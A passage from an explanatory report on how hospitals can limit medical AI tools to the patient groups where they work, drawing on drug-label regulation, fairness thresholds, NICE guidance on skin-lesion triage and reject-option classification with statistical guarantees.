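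A law could instead require equal accuracy, or make doctors liable when a tool's errors fall on a disadvantaged group. In the United States, a 2024 rule bars federally funded healthcare providers from discriminating through clinical algorithms. It was still in force in October 2026, although an executive order has told agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, built an economic model of how developers and doctors might respond to such liability. The doctor consults the tool only when unsure which of two treatments is right. For patients in the worse-served group, the share of cases in which the doctor consults it is

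(2ρ − 1) − 2[(1 − ρ)L + C] / b,

where ρ is the tool's accuracy for the group, b is the benefit of the right treatment, C is the doctor's net cost of using the tool once, and L is how heavily liability for following a wrong answer weighs on the doctor. With ρ = 0.8, b = 1 and C = 0.05, the doctor consults the tool in 50% of cases when L is zero and in 30% when L is 0.5. The liability is meant to protect these patients, but its first effect is an informal selective release that nobody has announced or justified. At higher levels, liability can push the developer to improve the tool for them, and use can recover.

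In the model, a developer required to make the tool equally accurate for both groups does so partly by letting accuracy fall for the advantaged group, because improving accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. Doctors who earn money from each use then consult the tool for more patients from the disadvantaged group, including some for whom the benefit is smaller than the cost. Luan and colleagues find that both groups can end up worse off when liability is low and the developer's fee per use is in a middle range. This result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that doctors know a tool's accuracy for each group, which they seldom do. But it shows that an accuracy rule can change who gets the tool as well as how well it works.

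### Levelling up by changing the threshold

Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to set a minimum for every group and improve performance for the groups below it, which they call levelling up. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) gives the condition as M(a) > t for every group a, where M is a measure such as sensitivity and t is the minimum. A performance floor has the same form, but developers who level up change the tool until every group passes, while a hospital that releases selectively takes the tool as it is and leaves out the groups that fail.

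In *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025) propose levelling up as an answer to the unfairness of selective deployment. Their model is bowel cancer screening with a test that doesn't use AI. Screening programmes measure blood in a stool sample and refer people above a threshold, usually for a colonoscopy. Women with bowel cancer tend to have less blood in their stool than men, so a single threshold misses more of their cancers. The UK uses 120 micrograms per gram for everyone. Sweden uses 80 for men and 40 for women, which has made detection more equal but led to more colonoscopies that find nothing. Raising the men's threshold could also equalise detection without extra colonoscopies, but it would miss more cancers in men. Abdulrahman and Trengove reject that as levelling down.

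They recommend adjusting thresholds only when tests show that the tool underdiagnoses a group and when a false alarm leads to a fairly safe procedure. They also want a person to check the result before anyone acts on it. A trial they cite found no perforations or deaths within 30 days among about 12,000 people who had a colonoscopy. The bigger obstacle is that a health service may not have the staff or equipment for the extra procedures.

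The skin network could lower the tool's threshold for nail and mucous-membrane lesions until it flagged 29 of the 30 test cancers instead of 24. But a threshold chosen to fit 30 known cancers will probably do worse on new ones, so the network would need a fresh test with at least 59 new cancers. A lower threshold would also cause more false alarms. If the share of benign lesions flagged rose from 30% to 80%, dermatologists would see 776 of the group's 970 benign lesions instead of 291. If the threshold were low enough, the tool would flag everything and a dermatologist would see every patient, just as if the network had excluded the group. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if the tool can still tell many benign lesions from cancers. The network has no test results for children, so it has no basis for setting a threshold for them.

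Abdulrahman, Trengove and Vandersluis all listed the drug company GSK as an affiliation, and Vandersluis also co-wrote the paper by Goetz and colleagues. The papers in the debate over selective deployment are therefore not all independent of one another.

### When the excluded group is already worse served

Goetz and colleagues accept selective deployment more readily when the groups differ biologically, as men and women with breast cancer do, than when they differ socially. Marginalised people are more likely to be missing from the training data, so a rule that excludes whoever is missing will keep excluding them. The exclusion can also sustain itself if it stops the developer from collecting results on the people left out. Goetz and colleagues want excluded patients to see an expert clinician so that they receive an equivalent standard of care.

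That standard may be hard to reach. NICE reports that skin cancer is more difficult to detect on black or brown skin and that later diagnosis has led to worse outcomes. DERM's maker told NICE that a third of high-risk skin cancers are wrongly put on routine pathways, where patients can wait up to 12 months, and that this happens more often to people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. The company has a commercial interest in making ordinary care look bad. But if its claim is right, patients sent back to ordinary care to avoid the tool's mistakes still face those of the existing service.

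The NHS moved away from waiting. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recounts that NICE's draft guidance on DERM recommended more research, but the final version allowed hospitals to use the tool in the meantime. Missed cancers were not the only harm from waiting. Of the more than 650,000 people urgently referred for suspected skin cancer in 2023/24, 120,000 waited longer than the 28-day standard to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out.

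NICE asks for a professional to review the result when a patient has black or brown skin, which is a middle course between releasing the tool to these patients and excluding them. The company's data showed no missed cancers in this group, but NICE's draft *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* put the group's share of all the data at around 3%. The result is much like the 12 out of 12 in the running example. The review means that patients don't depend on an unproven tool, while the health service still learns how well it performs. NICE left the recommendation unchanged when it reviewed the guidance in March 2026.

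The review catches some of the cancers that DERM misses, but not all. NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM alone finds 95% of cancers, adding a professional's review raises that to around 98%. A reviewer who finds 90%, and whose misses are independent of the tool's, would raise it to 99.5%, but some cancers are probably hard for both to detect. A review by NHS staff costs an extra £8.20 per referral and takes time that the tool was supposed to save.

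Limits that don't mention race can still affect some racial groups more than others. For example, DERM excludes lesions on palms and soles, where NICE notes that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have them. Luan and colleagues point out that an American provider who openly made the use of AI depend on a patient's race would face a discrimination claim. Basing a limit on whatever affects the tool's performance is safer and better science. NICE's clinical experts advised researchers to measure skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which estimates melanin more accurately than the Fitzpatrick scale.

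### A decision rule

A hospital could work through the following steps for each group.

1. **Check that staff or software can recognise the group before the tool acts.** If they can't, the hospital can't exclude it. Vandersluis and Savulescu would then wait until the tool works reasonably well for everyone.
2. **Compare the tool with the care the group gets now**, counting missed cancers, false alarms and waiting times, and using the pessimistic end of the tool's confidence interval. If the tool is better, release it to the group and publish the group's results. Add a fixed floor such as 95% only where existing care is strong.
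3. **If the tool is worse, try a different threshold**, provided that false alarms do little harm and somebody has time to deal with them. Test the new threshold on new cases. If it fails, exclude the group.
4. **If the evidence is too thin to tell, run the tool but leave the decision to a clinician.**
5. **Before switching the tool on for anyone, make sure that care for the excluded groups will not get worse**, and that someone has a budget and a deadline for testing them.

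In the running example, the tool would act alone for adults with lighter skin. Dermatologists would keep deciding on nail and mucous-membrane lesions unless a lower threshold passed a new test. For adults with darker skin, the test was too small to show whether the tool beats the dermatologists' 90%, so a dermatologist would review every result. For children, the tool would run in the background without affecting their care.

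The rule depends most on the share of cancers that the network's dermatologists find in each group, which the network has only assumed. If they found only 75% of cancers under nails and on mucous membranes, they would miss 7.5 of the 30 each year while the tool would miss 6, so excluding those patients would harm them.

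## Writing the limits down as drug labels do

The hospital network has decided what to do with each group of patients, and its managers now have to write those decisions down so that a nurse with a camera can apply them. Drug makers have written limits like these for decades. American drug label rules also separate two statements that AI developers tend to merge: that a product fails in some group, and that nobody knows how well it works there.

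### What a drug label has to contain

In the United States, the official label of a prescription drug is a long document for doctors. Section 201.57 in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) sets out its contents. The layout dates from FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006), and the current online edition of the regulations, the eCFR, keeps the same order of headings. The label begins with a summary, followed by 17 numbered sections, four of which contain most of the limits on who should take the drug.

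The Indications and Usage section of a drug label lists the conditions that the drug treats, prevents or diagnoses. The manufacturer needs substantial evidence for each one, normally from adequate and well-controlled studies, and may not suggest other uses elsewhere in the label. The section also states any limitations of use. If the evidence supports the drug only in some patients, such as those with mild disease, the manufacturer must say so and describe what remains uncertain. If doctors need a particular test to select patients, the section must name it.

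Contraindications covers the situations that rule the drug out, which may depend on a patient's age, sex, illnesses or other medicines.

The Warnings and Precautions section covers serious hazards that doctors can manage or weigh against the benefit. A warning needs less proof than a contraindication. The manufacturer must add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm, even if the link is not certain. The FDA can also require a warning about a use that the label doesn't include, if doctors commonly prescribe the drug that way and the risk is significant.

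The "Use in Specific Populations" section of a drug label has subsections on pregnancy, breastfeeding, fertility and contraception, children, and people aged 65 and over. Manufacturers can add others, such as one on patients with kidney disease.

### Known hazards and missing evidence

The regulation limits what can count as a contraindication: "Known hazards and not theoretical possibilities must be listed." If nobody has shown that a drug causes severe allergic reactions, its maker can't list allergy as a contraindication just to be safe. If there are no known contraindications, the section must read "None".

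Drug labels list missing evidence about particular groups of patients under "Use in Specific Populations." When a drug lacks adequate evidence in children, the label includes the sentence "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established." If the drug also poses a specific hazard to children, the manufacturer must describe that hazard, so the standard sentence can't conceal it. For older patients, the regulation provides one statement for trials that included too few of them to show whether they respond differently from younger patients, and another for trials that included enough and found no difference. The second statement also gives the share of participants who were older. If older patients are known to respond differently, the manufacturer must describe the difference.

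AI developers' exclusions seldom make this distinction. The skin tool DERM, for example, is not for patients under 18 or for lesions on palms and soles. A clinic that has only the list of exclusions can't tell whether the tool missed cancers in those groups or was never tested on them. The difference matters because the tool needs to be studied in an untested group but improved for a group in which it failed.

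Developers can gain from blurring the distinction between "contraindicated" and "not established" in either direction. A developer who calls an untested group contraindicated looks careful and avoids questions about when a study will start. An ethics committee may also hesitate to approve a study in patients for whom the tool is labeled contraindicated. Calling a failure "not established" hides a bad result. The vendor in the running example would probably rather print those words for nail lesions than admit that the tool missed 6 of 30 cancers. Listing every conceivable danger also makes it hard for readers to spot the one that testing found.

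If an AI tool clears patients without a doctor, its label has to state what happens to patients for whom its safety is "not established". A doctor who reads that a drug's safety in children is not established can still decide whether to give it to the child she is treating, but nobody makes that decision when a tool acts alone. This is a reasonable argument for writing "do not use" more freely for AI than for drugs. However, stating what happens to these patients protects them just as well as calling them contraindicated, and it doesn't misreport the evidence.

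### A label for the skin tool

Under these rules, the network could write the following label. The results come from the vendor's test, and the bounds are the 95% confidence bounds calculated earlier.

| Heading | Text |
|---|---|
| Indications and usage | Sorting skin lesions in adults aged 18 or over with lighter skin, from photographs by trained clinic staff. The tool may clear a lesion as benign without a dermatologist's review. |
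| Selecting patients | Staff measure skin tone with a spectrophotometer before using the tool and apply the cut-off from the vendor's test. |
| Contraindications | Lesions under nails or on mucous membranes, at any age and with any skin tone. The tool found 24 of 30 cancers (80%; bounds 64% and 91%). A dermatologist decides. |
| Warnings | The tool missed 12 of 400 cancers in the indicated group. Patients should come back if a cleared lesion grows, bleeds or changes. |
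| Adults with darker skin | Performance not established. The tool found 12 of 12 cancers, too few to show whether it meets the 95% floor. A dermatologist reviews every result. |
| Children | Performance not established. The test included no children. The tool may run in the background, but a dermatologist decides without seeing its result. |
| Version | Valid only for the software version, match settings and camera in the vendor's test. |

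The label has to give the number of cancers as well as the percentage, because some readers will find it odd that the group with a perfect score gets a weaker statement than the group with 97%.

The contraindication for nails and mucous membranes is the hardest to justify. Under the drug rule, the risk must clearly outweigh any possible benefit. The tool probably finds fewer of these cancers than the network's dermatologists do, but the test leaves a small chance that it finds slightly more. The network considers the contraindication justified because the likely loss is large and any gain would be small and unlikely, although a strict reader might prefer a warning until a larger test is done. The contraindication also assumes that a dermatologist is available, so a clinic without one would have no grounds for it.

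Drug regulation also offers a way to handle children, for whom the network would need more than a century to collect 59 cancers. The FDA can approve a drug for children based on good adult studies plus supporting data, and the label must then explain that the evidence came mainly from adults. The justification is that the disease and the drug's action are similar in adults and children. Such similarity is harder to argue for an image model, because nobody can state exactly which features it relies on. The network could at least test the tool on children's benign moles, which are plentiful. A high rate of false alarms would be an early sign that the tool works poorly on young skin, though a low rate would not show that it detects cancers in children.

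### Labels for AI products

Nsoesie and Ghassemi (2024), in *Using labels to limit AI misuse in health*, proposed that AI systems in health care carry "responsible use" labels modelled on drug labels. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi said the label should state the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. Time matters because a model trained on records from the Covid-19 pandemic learned from unusual medical practice. Place matters because models often do worse when a hospital elsewhere adopts them. The label would cover approved and unapproved uses, warnings, side effects, completed studies and "ingredients", meaning the training data. Developers and the hospitals deploying the model would draft it, and government agencies could check the claims before anyone used the model on patients. Ghassemi also expects labels to help during development, because a developer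 who will have to disclose that the training data came only from men has a reason to include women.

Outside medicine, the usual document is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It has a field for out-of-scope uses, which the paper compares to the warnings on food and toys. One of the paper's sample entries rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The entry gives no reason, so a user can't tell whether the model failed on short texts or nobody tested them. Another part of the card asks for results by group, which supplies some of the missing information if the developer fills it in properly. A better out-of-scope field would have two columns, one for failures, with the test results, and one for untested uses.

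The United States briefly required something similar of software inside electronic health records. ONC (2024), the federal office that certifies such software, revised its criteria for decision-support tools. From January 2025, developers of certified software that included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, as well as its intended use and population, known risks and limits, training data, validation, performance and maintenance plan.

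ONC published a deregulatory rule in October 2026 that removes this requirement. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. The final rule removes only 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, instead of the 34 proposed, but it still drops the attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination.

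A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not clinicians at the bedside. Theirs is the better argument, because a purchasing committee can use a list of validated populations even if no doctor sees it. Many decision-support tools also fall outside the FDA's device review, so only the discrimination rule remains for them. A hospital can still demand the 31 attributes in its contract, and again with each update, but a small hospital has little power to insist.

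The European Union's AI Act takes the opposite course for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many AI medical devices. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the input data it needs and the arrangements for human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give its performance for the specific groups on which it is intended to be used. That clause leaves a gap for selective deployment, because a vendor who sells the skin tool only for adults with lighter skin would not have to publish its results for nail lesions. Another clause requires providers to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, including foreseeable misuse. The failure on nails would belong there, but so would hazards that nobody has observed, which the drug rule separates from known ones.

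Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 13 was to apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. On either timetable, makers of AI medical devices do not yet have to comply.

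One of the most specific labels belongs to IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In April 2018 it became the first device that the FDA authorised to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. Its label specifies the user (a health care provider), the patients (adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy), the finding (more than mild retinopathy) and the model of camera. In the supporting study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, the device correctly identified 87.4% of those with the condition and 89.5% of those without it.

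The FDA's announcement also listed people whom clinics should not screen with the device. They include patients with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, those who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, and those who are pregnant. Patients with persistent vision loss need an eye specialist whatever a screening test shows. Pregnant patients are excluded because retinopathy can worsen very fast during pregnancy, and the device is not meant to assess rapid change. Neither exclusion is based on evidence that the device misread such patients' eyes. A drug label would probably list use in pregnancy as "not established" unless someone had shown harm.

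### Whether doctors keep to the label

A precise label helps little if nobody follows it, and experience with drug labels is discouraging. The heartburn drug cisapride could cause life-threatening heart rhythm disturbances in patients with certain illnesses or on certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA declared the drug contraindicated for these patients. The label's boxed warning included the new limits, and the manufacturer wrote to health professionals about them.

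Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, compared the year before the label change with the year after, using records from two managed care organisations and a state Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. They checked the records of 24,840 users in the first year and 22,459 in the second for the conditions and medicines on the label. The share of users for whom the drug was contraindicated fell from 26% to 24% at one managed care organisation, from 30% to 28% at the other, and from 60% to 58% in the Medicaid programme. The improvement was also minor among people who started the drug after the change, for whom a doctor had to make a fresh decision.

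The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the new label. The total number of users also fell by about 10%, so the number of patients at risk may have dropped by more than the percentages suggest. Even so, more than half of the Medicaid users were still taking a drug that the label ruled out for them.

*Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride* (Pharmaceutical Online, 2000) lists 341 reports of heart rhythm abnormalities in people taking cisapride by the end of 1999, including 80 deaths. Such reports do not prove that the drug caused each case. In early 2000 the FDA tried another warning, which told doctors to check the heart with an electrocardiogram before prescribing the drug (Gottlieb, 2000, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*). A few months later the manufacturer stopped ordinary sales and supplied the drug only to patients who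 met eligibility criteria.

Doctors also neglect instructions to monitor patients. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, could damage the liver, and the FDA intervened four times to get doctors to test for this. According to a study summarised in Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, the share of patients with some liver testing before treatment rose from 15% to 44.6%. But only 33.4% had a follow-up test after one month, and 13% after five months of continuous use. Fewer than 5% had every test the FDA required. Doctors seem less likely to follow an instruction they must carry out repeatedly than one they carry out once. This should concern the network, because its label asks dermatologists to review every result for patients with darker skin, and a reviewer may stop looking closely after agreeing with the tool a hundred times.

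"Not established" does not stop doctors from prescribing either. Off-label prescribing is lawful in the United States, although companies may not promote it. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used a national survey to examine 160 common drugs in 2001. About 21% of the uses were off-label, and 73% of those had little or no scientific support. One cause is that adding an indication can cost a manufacturer more than the new use would earn, as Lopez-Martinez notes in *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (2024). The skin tool's vendor is in the same position with the network's 500 children a year.

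Off-label use is sometimes justified. Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues followed about 46,000 primary care patients in Quebec for *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (2016). Off-label prescriptions without strong evidence had a 54% higher rate of adverse events than labelled prescriptions, while those with strong evidence had about the same rate as labelled ones. Because doctors chose who got which drug, other differences between patients may explain part of this. Still, the result suggests that the evidence matters more than the label's wording, and that a label that lags behind good evidence keeps patients from useful treatments. An AI tool's label therefore needs a date by which somebody will review each "not established" entry.

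AI models don't reliably keep to the drug labels they are given. Lopez-Martinez gave Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, pictures of the labels of 35 medicines along with 14,300 computer-generated questions about known off-label uses. An automatic checker found off-label uses in 15.4% of the answers. About 14% of the answers it flagged were false alarms, and the checker could not detect advice that was off-label because of the patient's age or a contraindication. Newer models may well do better, but pasting a list of limits into a model's instructions is not a safe way to enforce them.

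The acne drug isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, and the American regulator replaced advice about it with compulsory checks. Since March 2006, a programme called iPLEDGE has required doctors, pharmacies and patients to register, and a pharmacist can dispense the drug to a woman who could become pregnant only after the system has a record of a recent negative pregnancy test. Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011) studied the effect in a large Californian health system. They found 2.67 pregnancies exposed to the drug per 1,000 courses of treatment under iPLEDGE, compared with 3.11 under the previous, looser programme. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

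The check can stop a woman who is already pregnant from starting the drug, but it can't prevent a pregnancy that begins during treatment. That depends on contraception, which pharmacists can't observe. Both programmes in the study required pregnancy tests, so the comparison doesn't show that checks are useless. With 29 exposed pregnancies in total, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit. The narrower lesson for AI is that software can block a 12-year-old's referral because the date of birth is in the record, but it can't enforce a limit that depends on something nobody recorded or that changes after the check.

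This evidence partly supports ONC's view that clinicians ignore labels. But Smalley and colleagues could count contraindicated prescriptions only because the label named the illnesses and medicines specifically enough to look up in patients' records. Without a written limit, nobody can measure how often staff break it, and engineers have no rule to build into technical gates that might enforce it. The network's label should therefore use terms that exist as fields in its records, such as age and body site, rather than phrases like "use with caution in unusual cases", which can't be checked against those records.

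### Where a model differs from a drug

A drug's composition is fixed, so the results of its original trial still apply to tablets made this year. But a vendor can update an AI model overnight, and a small change in settings can matter as much as a new model, as it did when UK police raised their face-recognition threshold. The label for an AI tool therefore has to name the version and settings it covers, and it expires when either changes.

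A drug label's summary must list recent major changes with their dates, and keep each one listed for at least a year. A similar list for an AI tool would help readers, but it would not show that the new version works. The skin tool passed so narrowly for adults with lighter skin that an update could easily fail. But retesting is much easier for software than for drugs. The vendor can run a new version on the stored photographs in an afternoon, whereas nobody can replay a drug trial with a different molecule. The stored photographs gradually stop resembling new ones, however, and if a vendor tunes each version on the same 442 cancers, good results on them will eventually be weak evidence that the tool works for other patients.

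The setting also affects a model more than it affects most drugs. An antibiotic works in much the same way in two hospitals, but an image model may do worse in one of them because the camera is different. A national label can only list the places where the model worked, so each hospital has to check whether it resembles them.

The comparison with drug labels fits general-purpose models least well. A drug has a short list of indications, and everything else is off-label. A chat model can summarise records, suggest diagnoses and draft letters, but its developer did not build it for any of these in particular. If the developer listed only the tasks with good evidence, nearly all actual use would be off-label, and users would learn to ignore the list. A general notice that the model does not give medical advice, used instead of a list, would not distinguish the tasks the model does well from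 those it does badly.

Ghassemi proposes stating unapproved uses explicitly when a model is this flexible. For example, a developer that has evaluated a model for turning clinical notes into billing codes can disclose that it tends to overbill for some conditions and overlook others. A hospital could also use the model to decide which patients see a specialist, so the label should list that as an unapproved use. Similarly, the FDA can require warnings about common off-label uses of drugs. A rule like this for consumer health chatbots would require developers to find out what people ask and publish the chatbot's results on popular questions, including those it was never meant to answer. For ChatGPT Health, the warning would report that the tool recommended less urgent care than necessary in about half of the emergencies tested.

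No developer can list every unsuitable use of a general model. But a hospital can write a label for its own deployment that covers one task, one version and one kind of user, and treat every other use as off-label until someone tests it. The billing department's model would then have a single indication, as a drug might, even though it could do far more.

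## Letting the model decline a case: the reject option

The network's label lets the skin tool act alone for adults with lighter skin. Some photographs of those adults will still be borderline or strange, and a reject option lets the tool pass those images to a dermatologist. The theory of when to do this began in the 1950s with C. K. Chow's work on character recognition, and Chow's 1970 paper is the starting point for most later work.

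### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs d. For each photograph, the model estimates the probability of every possible diagnosis. If it answers with a diagnosis that has probability p, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so 1 − p is the expected cost of that answer. The cheapest answer is the most probable diagnosis, whose probability is p_max. The model should therefore answer when

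1 − p_max ≤ d, which is the same as p_max ≥ 1 − d,

and decline otherwise. The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual cases, so taking the cheaper option each time also gives the lowest total.

If one error is as bad as ten reviews, then d, the burden of a review relative to an error, is 0.1, and the model answers only when its top diagnosis has a probability of at least 90%. With two possible diagnoses, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50%, so a model with d above 0.5 never declines. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses a form of the rule that suits many diagnoses, in which the model declines if none of them has a probability above 1 − d. A developer can then train one yes-or-no classifier per diagnosis to judge only whether that diagnosis has a probability above 1 − d.

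### When some errors cost more than others

A missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general version of Chow's rule, in which each kind of mistake has its own loss, a number for how bad it is. For each possible answer, the model multiplies the loss of every mistake by its probability and adds the results to get the expected loss. It gives the answer with the lowest expected loss, unless declining has a lower one.

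Suppose the network assigns a loss of 100 to a missed cancer, 1 to a needless referral for biopsy and 0.5 to a dermatologist's review. If p is the probability that a lesion is cancer, the expected losses are as follows.

| Decision | Expected cost | p = 0.2% | p = 3% | p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge the patient | 100p | 0.2 | 3 | 70 |
| Refer directly for biopsy | 1 − p | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
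| Hand over to a dermatologist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Discharging a patient has a lower expected loss than a review when 100p is less than 0.5, so when p, the chance of cancer, is below 0.5%. Direct referral has a lower expected loss than a review when 1 − p is less than 0.5, so when p is above 50%. The tool sends all cases between these two thresholds for review.

The band narrows as the review cost rises. At a review cost of 0.8, the tool would hand over lesions with a chance between 0.8% and 20%. At 0.99 or more, it would hand over nothing, because even for the hardest case, a lesion with a chance of about 1%, the expected cost of letting the tool decide alone is 0.99.

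Researchers have studied the same arrangement in breast screening. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to combine AI with radiologists, calls it decision-referral triage. The software clears the lowest-scoring mammograms, recalls the women with the highest scores, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. A simpler version, gatekeeper triage, only clears the lowest-scoring mammograms, and in the studies reviewed it removed between 20% and 70% of examinations from radiologists' workload. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation on past mammograms in which decision-referral triage cut radiologists' workload by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, with sensitivity no worse than the radiologists'.

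### Doubtful probabilities and unknown costs

Chow's rule minimizes expected loss only if the tool's probabilities are right. Of the lesions the tool scores at a 0.5% chance of cancer, one in 200 should be cancerous. If its estimates are three times too low, a lesion scored at 0.4% has a 1.2% chance of being cancer. The tool will discharge that patient at an expected loss of 1.2, compared with 0.5 for a review. Errors of this size are hard to detect at such low probabilities. Among 1,000 lesions scored at 0.5%, there would be five cancers on average if the estimate were right and 15 if it were three times too low.

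*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) considers exact probabilities impossible to obtain in practice and favours choosing the thresholds from the model's error rates on test data.

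The costs are no easier to estimate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of assigning a cost to disengaging a car's autopilot. In the running example, the discharge threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed cancer. A manager who sets the cost of a missed cancer at 1,000 instead of 100 would lower the threshold from 0.5% to 0.05%. The cost of a review also changes from day to day, because an extra referral delays other patients more when the clinic is already full.

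Managers don't have to set d, the penalty for declining a case, directly. Franc and colleagues compare Chow's approach with two others. One fixes the highest acceptable selective risk and maximizes coverage, and the other fixes the lowest acceptable coverage and minimizes selective risk. They prove that all three approaches lead to the same strategy, which is to rank cases by expected loss and answer those below a cut-off. The approaches differ only in how they set the cut-off. A score that puts cases in the right order is therefore enough, even if it is badly wrong as a probability. Any cut-off the managers choose still implies some value for d.

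### The risk-coverage curve

Let g(x) be 1 if the model answers case x and 0 if it declines. Coverage is then E[g(x)], and

selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / E[g(x)],

where E means the average over the cases the model will meet. The table below counts every error as a loss of 1.

Suppose the network takes 1,000 lesions with known diagnoses and sorts them by the tool's confidence. It then raises the threshold in steps, so the tool declines more lesions each time. The numbers are invented.

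| Coverage | Lesions answered | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |
| 90% | 900 | 45 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 800 | 24 | 3.0% |
| 60% | 600 | 9 | 1.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 20% | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |

The curve of selective risk against coverage falls steeply as coverage drops from 100%, then flattens. Declining the first 100 lesions avoids 35 errors. Lowering coverage from 60% to 40% means declining another 200 lesions but avoids only five more errors. The curve never reaches zero because the tool makes a few errors with high confidence, which only a very strict threshold would remove.

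If the model declined cases at random, this curve would be flat at 8% risk. A perfect rejector would decline exactly the 80 errors and reach zero risk at 92% coverage. Developers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it, which Franc and colleagues interpret as the expected selective risk if coverage were chosen at random. A hospital should instead compare two tools at the coverage it intends to use, because their curves may cross.

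Hendrickx and colleagues warn about another common measure, which compares the share of errors among declined cases with the share among all cases. A model can score well on it by declining only a few cases that it would very likely get wrong. A different measure is the share of all cases that the model either answers correctly or declines when it would have been wrong. At 80% coverage, the tool in the table answers 776 lesions correctly and declines 56 errors, for a score of 83.2%. But it also declines 144 lesions that it would have got right.

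Coverage depends heavily on the patients. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of software that clears X-rays without a radiologist, found that the share of X-rays handled automatically ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% and averaged 42.3%. Most of the variation came from whether a study used a general population or patients with a higher risk of disease. A vendor's coverage figure from a healthy screening population is therefore a poor guide to coverage at a clinic for people with symptoms.

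### A threshold with a guarantee

The network can't simply pick the row with a selective risk it likes. The counts come from one sample, and the true risk may be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv published a procedure that accounts for this:

1. Set aside m cases with known answers that played no part in training. Choose a target risk r* and an acceptable probability δ that the guarantee is false.
2. Sort the cases by the model's confidence, and try the middle case's score as the threshold.
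3. Count the cases at or above the threshold, n, and the errors among them, k.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk. This is the value of b that solves Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉, summed from j = 0 to k.
5. If b is below r*, lower the threshold so that the model answers more cases. Otherwise raise it. Return to step 3, halving the search range each time, for ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds in all.

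Step 4 is the calculation that the network used to test each group of patients, with a Bonferroni correction because the procedure tries several thresholds on the same data.

With 1,000 lesions there are ten rounds, so an overall 5% chance of a false guarantee allows 0.5% per round. At 80% coverage the observed risk is 3.0% and the bound is 4.9%, so a network with a target of 5% could have the tool answer about 80% of lesions. If the target were 3%, none of the thresholds in the table would pass, even though the observed risk falls to 1.0%. The bound is 3.1% at 40% coverage and rises to 4.6% at 20%, because 200 lesions are too few to show that errors are rare. Declining more cases no longer lowers the bound, so the network would need a larger sample to meet the 3% target.

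Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the procedure on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Using the network ResNet-50, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 2%, with 99.9% confidence, while answering almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. When only the first guess counted, the network could answer just 26% of the images at the same target. They used the largest of the network's final outputs as the confidence score. On ImageNet, this worked better than a more elaborate method that ran the network repeatedly with parts of it switched off. Their networks are long out of date, but the procedure works with any model that produces a confidence score.

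The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same source as the test sample. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) illustrate the risk in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, where prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 40–75% of the time under severe shift. The guarantee is also an average over all answered cases, so it may not hold for any particular group.

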